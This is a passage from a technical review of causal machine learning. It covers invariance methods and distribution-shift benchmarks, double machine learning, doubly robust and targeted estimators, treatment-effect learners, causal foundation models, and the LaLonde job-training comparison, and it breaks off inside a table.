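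The most surprising result was that adding anticausal features to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain on all five tasks that had them. Predictions from the anticausal features alone were no better in the training domain than always giving the same answer, and on two tasks they were extremely bad in the new domain.

Eight tasks had enough training domains to run IRM and four related algorithms that look for invariance, and none of the five improved on a standard model with the arguably causal features. Causal discovery algorithms rarely returned any causes. ICP returned some on one task out of six, and the PC algorithm did on four out of 14. For unemployment, PC returned the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is more plausibly a result of unemployment than a cause.

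### Misclassified features, missing causes and mild shifts

Nastl and Hardt chose the causal features by judgement and expect some mistakes. To test whether these mattered, they removed each causal feature in turn, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. These checks required another 468,000 models. Hardly any subset did significantly better in the new domain than the full set. The exceptions were all in one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly, and all of them lacked the feature for the skill being tested, such as rounding. That skill is clearly a cause of the answer, so these exceptions are not evidence for using causal features.

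These checks cannot account for unrecorded causes. In theory, predictions based on the complete set of parents are stable, but the causal set for hospital mortality contained five of 7,491 features.

The dose example shows how much a missing cause can matter. Suppose the developer has severity and the lab reading but not the dose. The best rule at the first hospital using severity alone is −C, with an average squared error of 2. At the second hospital, where doctors ignore severity, its error rises to 3. The best rule at the first hospital using both features is (2S − C)/3, and its error rises only from 0.67 to 0.78. The rule that includes the lab reading, an anticausal feature, is more accurate at both hospitals and its error rises less, which is the pattern Nastl and Hardt found.

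If the instrument at the second hospital also reads d units too high, the second rule's error becomes 0.78 + 0.44d². The causal feature is then better only if d is greater than √5, or about 2.2. When both causes were recorded, the threshold was 1.4.

In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features predicted best only after a strong shift, and real shifts may not be that strong. In the four tasks they plot in their main text, accuracy fell by only about one to eight percentage points in the new domain, a small fraction of what ERM lost on the original Colored MNIST test.

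The mechanism may also differ between domains. In Nastl and Hardt's example, smaller school classes may have improved results in Tennessee but improved them much less in California. In such cases, even a complete list of causes does not give an invariant predictor.

These results do not refute the theory, as Nastl and Hardt stress, but they are discouraging for developers who hope to use it. Developers usually have incomplete lists of causes and do not know how large the next shift will be. Under those conditions, restricting a model to known causes clearly worsens its predictions and has no demonstrated benefit on any of the 16 tasks.

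### A hidden confounder that shifts

In *When Shift Happens* (2025; ICLR 2026), Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues offer a single explanation for both sets of results. They argue that environments often differ in the distribution of a hidden confounder. When that distribution shifts, the relation between the recorded features and the outcome shifts too, so there may be no useful invariant rule. Features that do not affect the outcome can still improve prediction because they carry information about the confounder.

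Their illustration uses simulated data with four linear models, and we can adapt the dose example to match it. Suppose no hospital records severity, and average severity differs between hospitals. It is −2 at one training hospital and 2 at the other. Within each hospital, recovery is unrelated to dose, as before. But the hospital with sicker patients gives higher doses and has poorer recoveries, so in the pooled data recovery falls by 0.67 for each unit of dose.

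Now the developer uses the software at a third hospital, where average severity is 4. Suppose also that a nurse scores each patient on arrival, and that the score equals severity plus noise with variance 1. The score affects neither the dose nor recovery.

| Features | Rule learned from the two hospitals | Error at the third hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Dose, with its true causal effect | T | 69 |
| Dose | −0.67T | 5.67 |
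| Dose and nurse's score | 0.09T − 0.91 × score | 3.21 |
| Dose and the hospital's average dose | −(average dose) | 3 |
| Dose and severity | T − 2C | 1 |

The rule with the correct causal effect is by far the worst, because it does not account for patients at the third hospital being much sicker. The nurse's score removes much of the error, although it does not cause recovery. The hospital's average dose works even better here, because it equals average severity. In the simulation by Reddy and colleagues, summaries of each environment also recovered the correct direction of the relation, while IRM and two related methods got it wrong.

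Their theory goes further. It measures how much information a prediction Ŷ carries about the outcome by the mutual information I(Y; Ŷ), which is zero if the two are independent. They state that if a hidden confounder affects both features and outcome, and all the features are causes of the outcome or all are effects of it, then

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ(X); Y | E) − I(φ(X); Y | Ŷ),

where φ(X) stands for the features a model extracts and E for the environment. The first term on the right is the information the features carry about the outcome within each environment, and the second is the part the prediction fails to use. A good model should therefore learn the relations specific to each environment, not only those common to all.

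This equation does not hold in general, as the hospitals above show. Dose and recovery are independent within each hospital, so the first term is zero, and the equation implies that dose cannot help predict recovery. But −0.67T does predict recovery in the pooled data, because patients given a high dose are more likely to be at the hospital with sicker patients. The weaker claim that non-causal features can stand in for a hidden confounder does not depend on the equation.

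Reddy and colleagues also tested Nastl and Hardt's chosen features on tasks from the same study. The table shows average accuracy in percent. XGBoost combines many decision trees, Group DRO gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors, and V-REx penalizes differences in error between environments.

| Method | New domain: causal | New domain: arguably causal | New domain: all | Training domain: arguably causal | Training domain: all |
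|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 84.8 | 85.2 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 81.9 | 83.6 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 | 68.2 | 71.2 |
| V-REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 | 62.3 | 59.7 |

In the new domain, every method was least accurate with the small causal set. But three of the five methods were slightly more accurate there with the arguably causal features than with all the features. Restricting the neural network to the arguably causal features lowered its accuracy by 1.7 points in the training domain and raised it by 0.5 points in the new domain, which is the pattern that invariance theory predicts.

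The differences are small, and each figure is an average over five random choices of settings, without careful tuning, so the differences are weak evidence against Nastl and Hardt, who compared tuned models. XGBoost, the most accurate method, still did best with all the features. The table does suggest that the case for using all the features is less certain than the case against using only the few undisputed causes.

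It is harder to establish whether hidden confounders are responsible. Reddy and colleagues estimated how much the relation between features and outcome differs between environments, and reported large values for most tasks. The sizes of these estimates are not reliable, because the one for diabetes is 2.13, and this measure cannot exceed 1 bit (0.69 in natural units) for a yes-or-no outcome. Even a real difference would not prove hidden confounding. For example, states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, so the mechanism itself differs between them. Reddy and colleagues got their examples of possible confounders by asking the language model GPT-4o. Hidden confounding is a plausible explanation of their results, but they have not ruled out the alternatives.

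In a companion paper, *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues (2026) argue that boosting, the technique behind XGBoost, copes best because it implicitly finds suitable environments within the data. Other researchers are designing methods specifically for hidden confounding. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* proposes a model with a separate component for each value of the confounder. According to Reddy and colleagues, this method requires every confounder value in the new environment to have occurred in training, which would exclude a hospital with sicker patients than any in the training data. Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Boosted Control Functions*, instead develop a stronger notion of invariance for models with hidden confounding.

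### Whether the benchmarks contain the right shifts

Another response is that the tests are unsuitable. Invariance protects against features whose relation to the outcome changes, so it can't help much on data where these relations stay the same. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made a similar point about their own benchmark, noting that in six of its seven collections the domain affects how the images look but probably not how they map to labels. The exception, Colored MNIST, is artificial. They also doubted that anyone should expect a network trained on photographs to recognize cartoons, since a developer who needed that would collect some labeled cartoons.

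Nastl and Hardt give a reason why ordinary training may be the right choice for tabular data like theirs. Suppose the domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and people with the same recorded features have the same chance of the outcome in every domain. Then the best predictor in one domain is also the best in the others, and a model that comes close to it in the training domain needs no causal knowledge.

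This explanation conflicts with the one based on hidden confounding. Here the relation between the outcome and the full set of features is already stable, whereas under hidden confounding it is unstable and each useful extra feature makes it more stable. Collecting more features should help under either explanation, so accuracy comparisons alone have not settled which is correct.

The number of training domains may also be a problem. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, note that guarantees for invariant prediction usually assume many, varied domains. In their version, the training domains together must cover every combination of causal and misleading factors. For a classifier of cows and camels, this would mean photographs of both animals in every landscape. With only a few domains, nobody can check whether such a condition holds. They add that forcing a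 model to look the same in every domain may remove information it needs. By contrast, combining several networks, or averaging the weights from different points in one training run, has beaten ERM by a large margin without using causal knowledge.

When a benchmark does contain a reversed relation, the choice of algorithm can make a large difference, although most algorithms still fail. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports results for three domains that follow the pattern of Colored MNIST. In the domain with the reversed relation, ERM reached 21.1% accuracy, and 13 other algorithms, including IRM, reached between 20.3% and 27.6%. The paper's own method, which aims to isolate direct effects, reached 59.9%. The older methods failed even on the kind of shift that invariance is meant to handle, so the choice of benchmark cannot be the only reason for their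 poor record.

Nastl and Hardt conclude that the burden of proof is on the proponents of causal methods, who should provide real data sets on which these methods succeed. They name some candidates, such as predicting deaths in a hospital that has changed its clinical information system. Their demand seems fair. Proponents can reasonably defend the theory by saying that the benchmarks lack the right shifts, but a developer also needs evidence that those shifts are common.

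### Choosing between predictors with a few labeled cases

Much of the difficulty comes from having to choose a predictor before seeing any outcomes in the new environment. Kostin and colleagues avoid this by letting a few labeled cases from there decide between candidate predictors trained at the old hospitals. Their procedure for linear regression uses n such cases in two steps:

1. With half of the cases, fit a fresh linear model and discard every candidate whose predictions differ too much from it. If no candidate is left, use the fresh model.
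2. With the other half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average, discard those that differ too much from it, and repeat until no more drop out.

The first step ensures that the result is never much worse than ignoring the old hospitals altogether. The second works if the best candidate's error in the new environment is lower than the others' by at least about

log(number of candidates) / n.

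The guarantee also requires plenty of data from the old hospitals, a best candidate that is close to the best linear rule, and a minimum n that grows with the number of features. Picking the candidate with the smallest error on the labeled cases can require a margin of about the square root of the guarantee's margin. With 512 candidates and 100 labeled cases, the guarantee's margin is roughly 0.06 and the other is roughly 0.25, ignoring constant factors.

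When the difference is below the smaller margin, no method can reliably exploit it, although the proof covers only two candidates, whose errors differ by Δ. If n is less than some constant divided by Δ, then for any algorithm there are cases in which, with a fixed probability, its error exceeds the best possible by at least Δ/8, even with unlimited data from the old environment. The proof leaves open whether a longer list of candidates requires the extra logarithmic factor.

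The role of causal knowledge is to shorten the list. Kostin and colleagues simulate a version of their skin cancer example, with two causes and two symptoms, in which three of the four features shift by t. The causes alone have an error of 1, and the causes plus the stable symptom have an error of 0.5. Using all four features gives

1/3 + t²/9,

which is the lowest of the three until t reaches about 1.2, and lower than the causes alone until about 2.4.

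A developer who knows the graph and which features shift needs to consider only two candidate feature sets, the stable set and the full set. Testing for invariance across two earlier environments leaves eight candidates, and a developer with no such information must consider all 16. For small shifts, the procedure did about as well as the full set, whichever of the three lists it used. For large shifts, its error approached that of the stable set with all three lists, even with only four labeled cases. The shorter list had a clear advantage only for medium shifts, and that advantage was much smaller with eight labeled cases.

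Causal knowledge and labeled data can therefore partly substitute for each other. Kostin and colleagues also ran the procedure on measurements from the light tunnel and on gene activity in cells. ICP accepted no set of features for the gene data, so they gave the procedure all 512 possible subsets. Any gain on that data therefore came from the labeled cases rather than from causal knowledge.

### Causal structure as a preference

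Causal information can also guide a model without excluding any features. *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way in automated feature engineering, in which a program builds new features, such as ratios and products, from the original ones. The program first learns a causal graph from the data and sorts the features into direct causes, indirect causes and the rest. Three reinforcement learning agents then choose which groups to combine and how, and they receive a larger reward when an improvement in prediction involves likely causes.

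CAFE had the best score on 14 of 15 data sets without a deliberate shift. Replacing its causal groups with groups based on correlation made it worse, by 8% on one data set about wine. CAFE's results on three natural shifts are more relevant here, and they use US census data, as do four of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. Malarkkan and colleagues trained on data from California and tested on data from Texas and Ohio. They also trained on data from 2014 and tested on data from 2018. CAFE kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of its original performance. On two of the three shifts, a similar program without causal guidance gave worse results than the unaltered features.

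This is a success under natural shifts, but it does not contradict Nastl and Hardt. The study compared CAFE with other programs for building features, and CAFE always had access to the non-causal ones. An automated search can construct thousands of features that fit the training data by chance, so a preference for likely causes may help mainly by narrowing the search. Malarkkan and colleagues did not check the learned graph against a known one on these data, and their method assumes there are no hidden confounders.

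## How machine learning is used to estimate a causal effect

The drug regulator wants to know how much one more unit of the drug changes recovery, and how certain that answer is. Predictions of dose or recovery matter to the regulator only as steps toward that answer. An analyst therefore first chooses the quantity to estimate, then states the assumptions under which the records determine it, and only then fits any models. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same division of labor, in which practitioners establish identification from their knowledge of the subject, leaving a purely statistical learning problem.

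### The quantity and its assumptions

The usual choices are the average treatment effect and the conditional one. For a treatment that people either get (T = 1) or do not get (T = 0), the CATE is

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

where X stands for features recorded before the treatment, such as severity. Averaging the CATE over everyone gives the ATE.

These quantities can be computed from the records under the assumptions behind the back-door formula: consistency, no interference between people, ignorability, and overlap (also called positivity). No interference ensures that Y(t) is well defined. By ignorability, the mean of Y(t) among people with features x equals its mean among those of them who received t. By consistency, that is the mean of their recorded outcomes, and overlap ensures that there are such people to average over. Let μ₁(x) and μ₀(x) be the mean recorded outcomes with and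 without treatment among people with features x. Then τ(x) = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x), and the ATE is the average of τ(x) over the whole population.

The analyst cannot test ignorability on the records, because it concerns unobserved outcomes. Overlap is easier to check. The analyst estimates the propensity score, π(x) = P(T = 1 | X = x), the chance of treatment for a person with features x, and looks for values near 0 or 1. When the treatment is a dose, the average dose at each severity, m(c) = E[T | C = c], has a similar role in the estimation.

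The functions μ₁, μ₀, π and m are nuisance functions. The regulator has no interest in them, but the analyst needs them to estimate the effect. They can depend on hundreds of features in complicated ways, and machine learning is good at estimating such functions.

### Why a good predictor can give a bad estimate

The obvious plan is to learn how severity influences recovery, subtract that influence, and regress what remains on the dose. The trouble is that most machine learning methods regularize, which means that they pull their estimates towards something simple to avoid fitting noise. Suppose a method shrinks the influence of severity by 10%, from −2 to −1.8. After the subtraction, what remains of recovery is

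Y + 1.8C = T − 0.2C + U_Y.

The dose has variance 2 and its covariance with severity is 1, so the slope on dose is (2 − 0.2)/2 = 0.90 instead of 1. The slope is too low because a little of the harm done by severity is still in the data and is included in the drug's estimated effect.

The rule 0.9T − 1.8C predicts very well, with an average squared error of 1.02 when the best possible is 1, but it gives a poor estimate of the effect. With 400 patients, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 0.036, so the bias is 2.8 standard errors, and a nominal 95% interval would contain the true effect only about one time in five.

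More data would reduce the shrinkage, but usually not fast enough. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) shows that the bias of this plan is proportional to the error in the learned function. That error typically falls more slowly than 1/√N, where N is the sample size, while the standard error falls at that rate, so the confidence interval narrows faster than its center approaches the true effect.

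### Double machine learning

Their remedy is to predict the dose as well as the recovery, hence the name double machine learning. In the dose example it goes as follows:

1. Divide the patients at random into a few groups, say five.
2. For each group, train two models on the patients in the other four. One predicts dose from severity and the other predicts recovery from severity, without using the dose.
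3. Apply both models to the group that was left out, and record by how much each patient's dose and recovery differ from the predictions. These differences are the residuals.
4. Pool the residuals from all five groups and regress the recovery residuals on the dose residuals. The slope is the estimated effect.

The dose residual is the part of the dose that severity does not explain, which is U_T in the dose example. It resembles a small, unplanned randomization of doses in the hospital, and the last step is to measure how recovery varied with it.

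The correct nuisance functions here are C for the dose and −C for recovery. (Recovery falls by only one unit per unit of severity when we ignore the dose, because sicker patients also get more of the drug.) Suppose again that regularization shrinks both by 10%, to 0.9C and −0.9C. The residuals are then

- dose: T − 0.9C = 0.1C + U_T
- recovery: Y + 0.9C = −0.1C + U_T + U_Y

The covariance of the two residuals is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and the variance of the dose residual is 1 + 0.01 = 1.01. The estimate is therefore 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98. Errors of 10% in both models make this estimate about 2% too low, whereas an error of 10% in one model made the first plan's estimate 10% too low.

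To see why, let the dose model shrink by a fraction a and the recovery model by a fraction b. The same calculation gives

estimate = (1 − ab) / (1 + a²).

The error depends only on the products ab and a². If the dose model is exactly right (a = 0), the estimate is 1 no matter how wrong the recovery model is. If only the recovery model is right, a 10% error in the dose model changes the estimate by only 1%.

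Chernozhukov and colleagues call this property Neyman orthogonality, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. Most estimators choose the effect θ that makes the average of some expression, the score, equal to zero. Here the score is

[Y − ℓ(C) − θ(T − m(C))] × (T − m(C)),

where ℓ is the recovery model and m is the dose model. A score is orthogonal if, at the true values, the derivative of its mean with respect to the nuisance functions is zero. Small errors in those functions then have no first-order influence on the estimate, and only squares and products of errors remain.

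### How accurate the nuisance models must be

Products of small errors are much smaller than the errors themselves, so the nuisance models can be fairly inaccurate. Suppose the shrinkage in the dose example is 10% with 400 patients and falls slowly, in proportion to N^(−1/4). The table compares the first plan with double machine learning.

| Patients | Shrinkage | Bias of first plan | In standard errors | Bias of double machine learning | In standard errors |
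|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10% | −0.10 | 2.8 | −0.020 | 0.4 |
| 40,000 | 3.2% | −0.032 | 8.9 | −0.0020 | 0.4 |
| 4,000,000 | 1% | −0.010 | 28 | −0.0002 | 0.4 |

For double machine learning, N^(−1/4) is the borderline, where the bias stays a fixed fraction of the standard error. If the nuisance errors fall any faster, the bias becomes negligible. For this score, the exact rate condition is

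√N × (error of dose model) × (error of dose model + error of recovery model) → 0,

where each error is a root mean square. A very good dose model can make up for a poor recovery model. In a trial where the experimenter knows how doses were assigned, the first error is zero, and the recovery model only has to converge to the right function at some speed.

Under this condition and some milder ones, the estimate is approximately normal around the true effect, and a 95% confidence interval is

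estimate ± 1.96 × σ/√N, with σ² = E[V²U²] / (E[V²])².

V is the part of the dose that severity does not explain, and U is the noise in recovery. In the dose example σ is 1, so with 400 patients the estimate of 0.98 has an interval of about 0.88 to 1.08.

The method relies on accidental variation in the dose, so weak overlap makes the estimate less precise and much more sensitive to nuisance errors. Suppose doctors followed severity almost exactly, so that V had a variance of 0.01 instead of 1. By the formula, σ would then be 10, and the interval would be ten times as wide. With the same 10% nuisance errors, the covariance of the residuals would be 0.01 − 0.01 = 0, so the drug would appear to have no effect.

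### What cross-fitting prevents

In cross-fitting, the analyst trains the models on one set of patients and applies them to another, then swaps the sets so that every patient is used. This prevents a different error from the one orthogonality removes. Suppose the analyst instead trains and applies the recovery model on the same patients, and the model overfits by moving each prediction 10% of the way towards that patient's actual recovery. The recovery residuals are then 10% too small, so even with a correct dose model, the estimated effect is 0.9 instead of 1.

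Chernozhukov and colleagues construct a similar artificial case in which the model converges to the truth almost as fast as any model could, yet the bias still grows relative to the standard error. Cross-fitting removes this bias because a patient's own noise cannot influence that patient's prediction. They found that four or five groups usually worked better than two. The estimate depends somewhat on the random division, so they also recommend repeating the procedure with several divisions and reporting the median.

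### Doubly robust and targeted estimators

Regressing residuals on residuals is designed for an effect that is the same for everyone. Other estimators have the same product property without this restriction. They are easiest to understand with a yes-or-no treatment, so suppose a hospital records only whether each patient was mildly or severely ill and whether they got the drug.

| | Mild (half of patients) | Severe (half of patients) |
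|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting the drug | 20% | 80% |
| Mean recovery with the drug | 1 | −1 |
| Mean recovery without it | 0 | −2 |

The drug raises recovery by one unit in both groups. But most of the patients who got it were severely ill, so mean recovery was −0.6 with the drug and −0.4 without it. Comparing these means directly gives an effect of −0.2.

The doubly robust estimator computes the following value for every patient and averages it:

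μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) + T × (Y − μ₁(X)) / π(X) − (1 − T) × (Y − μ₀(X)) / (1 − π(X)).

The first two terms give the effect that the outcome models predict. The other terms correct this prediction using the models' errors, with more weight on patients whose treatment was unusual for people like them. For example, only one in five patients with mild illness got the drug, so the error for each of those who did is multiplied by five.

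If the outcome models ignore severity, they predict −0.6 with the drug and −0.4 without it for everyone. If the propensity score is right, the weighted treated patients represent the whole hospital, whose mean recovery with the drug would be 0, so the correction for them is 0 − (−0.6) = 0.6. The untreated patients add another 0.6 by the same reasoning, and the estimate is −0.2 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1. If instead the outcome models are right but the propensity score is wrongly set to 50% for everyone, the outcome models' errors average zero in each group, so the corrections are zero and the estimate is again 1. If both are wrong in these ways, the estimate is −0.2.

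This is why statisticians call the method doubly robust. With machine learning, both models are usually a little wrong, and the product property matters more. Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, state the condition as

√N × (error in μ) × (error in 1/π) → 0.

The second factor contains 1/π, so a small absolute error in a propensity score near zero can do great damage.

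Mark van der Laan and Daniel Rubin gave targeted learning its general form in 2006. The method corrects the outcome model's predictions instead of adding a correction at the end. In its simplest version, the analyst adds ε/π(x) to each prediction with the drug and subtracts ε/(1 − π(x)) from each prediction without it. The analyst uses the same ε throughout, choosing the value that makes the adjusted predictions best fit the recorded outcomes. The estimated effect is the average difference between the adjusted predictions with and without the drug.

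If we start from the outcome models that ignore severity, ε is 0.192. The adjusted predictions with the drug are 0.36 for mild patients and −0.36 for severe ones, and those without it are −0.64 and −1.36. Each prediction is still wrong by 0.64, but the average difference between predictions with and without the drug is exactly 1. The adjustment corrects the predictions only as far as the effect estimate requires. In large samples, this estimator and the doubly robust one are equivalent. Targeting has the advantage that its final estimate comes from an outcome model, so it can respect known limits, such as keeping a probability between 0 and 1.

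*An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) uses a simulation with 10,000 repetitions to separate the two ingredients. The simulation compares three estimators. The doubly robust estimator is the orthogonal one, while the other two use only outcome models or only propensity weights.

| Method | Cross-fitting | Bias | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust | Yes | 47 | 94.5% |
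| Doubly robust | No | 142 | 91.1% |
| Outcome models only | Yes | 595 | 83.4% |
| Propensity weights only | Yes | 756 | 85.1% |
| Outcome models only | No | 644 | 81.5% |
| Propensity weights only | No | 747 | 85.3% |

In this simulation, orthogonality mattered much more than cross-fitting, and cross-fitting did little for the methods without it.

### Effects that differ between people

A doctor may want to know whom the drug helps most, which requires the CATE. Several methods, called learners, estimate it using ordinary prediction models. Ma and colleagues describe the main ones.

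The S-learner trains a single model of the outcome with the treatment as one of its inputs. Its estimated effect for a person is the model's prediction with treatment minus its prediction without treatment. If the treatment is a weak predictor among many strong ones, regularization may shrink its influence, or drop it from the model and so make the estimated effect zero for everyone.

The T-learner trains one model on the treated and another on the untreated, then subtracts the second model's prediction from the first's. Separate models keep the treatment from being ignored, but their errors may not cancel. Suppose 50 patients got the drug and 5,000 did not. The model for the untreated can fit a detailed curve relating severity to recovery, while the model for the treated has to be nearly a straight line. The estimated effect will then vary with severity, even if the drug has the same effect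 on everybody.

The X-learner was designed with such imbalance in mind:

1. Train the two outcome models of the T-learner.
2. For each treated person, subtract the predicted untreated outcome from the actual outcome. For each untreated person, subtract the actual outcome from the predicted treated outcome.
3. Train one model of these imputed effects on the treated and another on the untreated.
4. Average the two models' predictions, commonly with weight 1 − π(x) on the model from the treated and π(x) on the other.

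When few people are treated, most of the weight goes to effects imputed with the accurate model of the untreated.

The DR-learner computes the doubly robust value for every person and trains a model to predict it from the person's features. A single value is a very noisy measure of that person's effect. In the two-group hospital, a mild patient who took the drug and had a recovery of 2 gets a value of 1 + (2 − 1)/0.2 = 6, even if all the nuisance functions are exact. But among similar people the values average to the CATE, and errors in the nuisance functions again affect the estimate mainly through their products.

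These recipes can use any prediction method. For example, *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) builds S-, X- and DR-learners on TabPFN, a neural network pretrained for ordinary prediction from tables.

Causal forests, which Stefan Wager and Susan Athey described in a 2018 paper, adapt decision trees, a prediction method, to estimate treatment effects. An ordinary decision tree splits people into groups with different outcomes, while a causal tree is designed to split them into groups with different treatment effects. It then estimates the effect within each final group, or leaf.

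Searching for differences in this way tends to exaggerate them. For example, suppose a randomized trial has 400 patients, half of them treated, and the drug works equally well for everyone, with noise of variance 1. If 20 irrelevant yes-or-no features each divide the patients in half, the largest apparent difference in effect between two halves will typically be about 0.4, although every true difference is zero. Honest splitting avoids this by using some patients to choose the splits and others to estimate the effects in the leaves. In the second group, the estimated difference across the chosen split is zero on average. The drawback is that each tree has fewer patients for each task.

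A forest grows many such trees on random subsamples. To estimate the effect for a new patient, the later version by Athey, Julie Tibshirani and Wager weights each recorded patient by how often the two fall in the same leaf, then regresses recovery residuals on dose residuals using those weights. This amounts to double machine learning that gives more weight to patients similar to the new one. Honesty also makes it possible to prove, under suitable conditions, that the estimates are approximately normal, so the analyst can report a confidence interval for each type of patient.

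### Networks trained on simulated causal problems

With all these methods, the analyst has to choose an estimator and train it anew on every data set. A causal foundation model is a network that has already learned to estimate effects from simulated problems. Simulation is necessary because the network needs correct answers to learn from, and no real data set contains both potential outcomes of the same person. Stith and colleagues describe the training as a loop:

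1. Draw a random structural causal model.
2. Generate a table of observational data from it, with features, treatment and outcome for each person.
3. Intervene on the treatment in the same model to obtain the true answer, such as the mean outcome if a certain person is treated.
4. Give the network the observational table and the person's features, and let it output a probability distribution for the answer. Adjust the network to raise the probability of the true answer.

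After training the network on millions of such problems, the developers freeze it. An analyst can then enter a new table and get an estimate in a single pass. These networks, mostly transformers like language models, are called prior-data fitted networks. The "prior" is the range of problems that the simulator generates. A perfectly trained network would follow Bayes' rule, assigning each possible answer a probability equal to that answer's share of the simulated problems that could have produced the table.

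The first three causal foundation models appeared in June 2025. All three handle treatments that people either get or do not get, but they differ in what they predict and the problems they were trained on.

| Model | What it predicts for a person with given features | Training problems |
|---|---|---|
| Do-PFN | The outcome under do(T = t) | Many kinds of graph, some with hidden confounders, so the effect is not always identifiable |
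| CausalPFN | The mean outcome under each treatment | Ignorability and overlap always hold, so the effect is identifiable |
| CausalFM | The difference Y(1) − Y(0) | Separate networks for back-door, front-door and instrument problems, all identifiable |

In *CausalPFN*, Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) guarantee ignorability in how they build each problem. They take a real or simulated table, use some columns as features, and relabel two others as the mean outcomes with and without treatment. A random function of the features then sets each person's chance of treatment, strictly between 0 and 1. Nothing else influences the treatment, so there can be no hidden confounder.

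CausalFM, the model of Ma and colleagues, also covers two settings with hidden confounders. One is the front-door case, and the other requires an instrument, a variable that affects the treatment, influences the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no hidden cause with the outcome. In the dose example, a random supply shortage could be an instrument. If the shortage lowers the average dose by half a unit and average recovery by half a unit, each unit of dose must raise recovery by one unit, even if nobody recorded severity. The analyst has to decide which setting applies and pick the matching network.

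### Should the training problems be identifiable?

In the hospital that never recorded severity, helpful, useless and harmful drugs produce the same records. If a simulator generated these three cases equally often, a network trained perfectly on its output would assign a probability of one third to each of the effects 1, 0 and −1, however many patients were in the table. A network trained only on problems without hidden confounders would instead estimate an effect near 0, with more confidence as the number of patients grew.

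*Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is useful for a model to give a wide distribution when an effect is not identifiable. Analysts often cannot be sure that they recorded every confounder, and they could take the width as a warning. In the paper's simulations, Do-PFN's uncertainty reflected when effects were not identifiable, though it was slightly too wide for identifiable effects.

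When ignorability holds, theory favors training only on simulated problems in which the effect is identifiable. Balazadeh and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the estimates converge to the true mean outcomes as the table grows if and only if the simulated problems are identifiable. Ma and colleagues prove that if the simulator also generates problems that break the identifying assumptions, and their effects do not happen to cancel out, the estimate can stay wrong even on data that satisfy the assumptions. This is because confounded data can look the same as data that satisfy them.

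If the analyst has good reason to assume ignorability, using Do-PFN sacrifices precision. Otherwise, its wider distribution better reflects the uncertainty, but the width depends on how often the simulator produced strong hidden confounders, and the analyst cannot tell from the hospital's records whether that frequency is realistic.

A model trained on identifiable problems can still produce poor intervals. When Balazadeh and colleagues tested CausalPFN on kinds of functions absent from its training, its intervals were far too narrow. They corrected this by flattening the predicted distributions until the intervals covered enough of the recorded outcomes. The correction worked in all their tests, but it assumes that coverage of effects is at least as good as coverage of recorded outcomes, which they observed but did not prove.

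Melnychuk and colleagues found a further problem in the simulated data. They drew 512 training problems for each of several networks, including CausalPFN and CausalFM, and measured the gap between the true ATE and the plain difference in average outcomes between treated and untreated people. The gap was usually close to zero, whereas in the two-group hospital it is 1.2. Training on such problems can give a network a strong prior that confounding is mild, and the resulting bias may fade too slowly, or not at all, as data accumulate.

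Their remedy is to apply the doubly robust correction described earlier to every draw from the network's distribution of possible answers. This requires a distribution for the propensity score, which neither CausalPFN nor CausalFM supplies, so they built their version on TabPFN. In simulations, √N times the product of the nuisance errors fell as the tables grew, as the theory requires, but rose again beyond about 5,000 training rows. They attribute the rise to TabPFN's poor propensity score estimates for people whose chance of treatment was close to 0 or 1.

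## How accurate the estimated effects are

A developer who predicts recovery can check the predictions against what happens to new patients. The regulator can't check an estimated effect this way, because nobody ever sees the same patient both with and without the drug. Researchers who want to know how accurate their estimates are use three substitutes:

- Randomized experiments: they apply an observational method and compare its answer with a trial of the same treatment. The trial gives an average effect, with some sampling error, but not the effect on any one person.
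- Simulated outcomes: a computer generates both potential outcomes for each person, so every individual effect is known. The test is only as realistic as the simulator.
- Known null effects: they apply the method to an outcome that the treatment cannot have changed, such as one measured before the treatment began. The right answer is zero, so any other answer is a warning. Statisticians call this a placebo test.

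### Job training, four decades later

In the best-known comparison with an experiment, published in 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde used data from the National Supported Work program, which trained people with very poor job prospects and chose participants at random. In the experiment, training raised men's later annual earnings by about $886 and women's by about $851. LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from two national surveys, as an analyst without an experiment would have to. The standard methods of the time gave widely varying estimates, many of them large and negative.

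The surveyed men were a poor match for the men in the experiment, who earned about $3,000 on average in 1975, before the training. Men in the two surveys earned about $14,000 and $19,000 on average that year. In 1999, Dehejia and Wahba reanalyzed a subset of the men in the experiment who had an extra year of earlier earnings data. They used propensity scores to find comparable survey respondents, and their estimates came close to the experimental effect for this subset, $1,794.

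Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, reanalyzed the same subset with newer estimators, including double machine learning and a doubly robust estimator built on random forests. They estimated the average effect on the people who were trained. They also repeated the analysis after removing people who had no close counterpart in the other group. This trimming changes who is in the sample, so each trimmed sample has its own experimental benchmark.

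| Survey used for comparison | Experimental effect | Plain difference in earnings | Adjusted estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPS (15,922 men) | $1,794 | −$8,497 | All positive, several close to $1,794 |
| CPS, trimmed | $1,911 | $1,483 | Centered around $1,911 |
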